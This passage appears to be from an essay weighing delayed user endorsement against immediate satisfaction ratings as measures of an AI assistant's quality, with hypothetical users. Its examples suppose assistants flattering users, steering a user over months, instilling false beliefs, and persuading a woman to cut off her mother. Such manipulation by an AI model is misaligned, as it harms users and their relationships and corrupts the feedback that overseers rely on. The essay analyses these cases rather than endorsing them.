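Endorsement should do better than satisfaction when what makes a reply pleasant differs from what makes it good, and the user can later learn something that shows the difference. The clearest candidate is flattery of a user who is in a quarrel, provided she hears the other person's side before she gives her verdict. Another is unwelcome advice. Daniel's thumbs-down recorded his annoyance, and a year later he can judge what the advice led to. Endorsement also has an advantage when the user objects to the assistant's methods,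 since Ruth could not object to months of steering at the end of one chat.

Endorsement and satisfaction should work about equally well when the user can judge an answer immediately and the answer doesn't change what she values. If the assistant explains a visa form clearly, asking her again in six months takes effort without adding information. The two measures can also be equally bad. Users who adopted false beliefs tended to rate those conversations highly, and unless somebody corrects the beliefs, these users will repeat the mistake with more conviction when asked later. Both measures also miss harms to people the user never hears from.

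Endorsement can track moral improvement less well than satisfaction does when the influence has changed the standard by which the user judges it. An immediate rating still partly reflects her earlier standard. Suppose an assistant tells Leila, over several weeks, that her mother is a burden she should drop. In the first week she is upset and gives it one star. By the summer she has stopped calling her mother, has found good reasons for it, and endorses the change calmly and at length. Her first reaction was the better evidence, and a company that replaced it with her later verdict would lose that evidence. Endorsement is also the worse guide when only a few articulate users complete the reflection, or when an AI with the same slant leads them through it. In those cases, a sudden drop across millions of quick ratings may reveal a harmful update weeks before the first considered verdicts arrive.
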